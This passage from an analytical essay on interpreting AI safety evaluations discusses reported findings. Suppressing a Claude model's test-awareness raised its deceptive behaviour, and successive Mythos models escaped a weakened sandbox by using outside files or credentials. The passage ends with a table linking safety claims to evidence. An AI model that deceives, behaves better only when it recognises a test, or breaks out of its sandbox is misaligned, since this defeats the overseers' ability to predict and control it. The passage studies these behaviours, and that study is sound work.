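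Claude Opus 4.7 provides the closest example of a located but unexplained difference. longform.social's *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card*, a secondary summary, reports that when Anthropic suppressed the model's internal representations of being in a test, deceptive behaviour increased more than it had in earlier models. Anthropic said the finding needed more work and released the model without fully resolving it.

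The increase has at least two possible explanations. The model may behave honestly partly because it recognises tests, in which case it could behave worse in ordinary use than its scores suggest. The intervention may instead have damaged something else that honest answers depend on, and the increase would then be weak evidence about ordinary use. Suppressing unrelated representations by the same amount would help distinguish these explanations.

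The same question affects the newest results. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (November 2026) reported on more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox. A model could solve most of them only by escaping. Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of the scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. But Mythos 5.2 and its sister model Fable 5.2 also expressed suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model that they were in a test. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes their behaviour in the real world harder to predict.

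The drop from 21% to 3.1% is good evidence that something changed, but nobody can tell how much safer the new model is in practice without knowing how much of the drop depends on the model recognising the test. An explanation would therefore directly affect a decision about release.

The commentator thezvi complains more broadly in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that Anthropic gathers a great deal of data, sees the numbers go up with each model, and then judges whether they cross a threshold without having made clear which number would. He thinks most of the resulting decisions are good. In *GPT 5.5*, he concludes that the alignment of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 seems similar to that of previous models, but that its card gives too little information compared with Anthropic's.

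### Matching the claim to the evidence

| Claim | Minimum evidence | What would overturn it |
|---|---|---|
| Training changed something. | The difference is larger than after harmless training of the same kind. | Harmless training produces differences just as large. |
| Training taught the model this behaviour. | The behaviour appears on new prompts, and a placebo model lacks it. | The original or placebo model shows it just as often. |
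| An intervention suppresses the behaviour. | The rate falls on new prompts and formats, while refusals and ordinary abilities stay intact. | The behaviour returns after rephrasing or light retraining, or a random intervention works equally well. |
| The explanation predicts behaviour on new inputs. | Predictions written down in advance come true for kinds of input that played no part in finding the explanation. | The predictions fail, or do no better than guesses from past test scores. |
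| The new version is safer in ordinary use. | Its failure rate is lower even when it doesn't recognise the test, and its failures do no more damage. | Failures rise when the test becomes harder to recognise. |
| Nothing else harmful changed. | After reversal of a small explained part, the models nearly match on varied and adversarial inputs, including the worst cases. | Someone finds a single harmful difference outside the explained part. |
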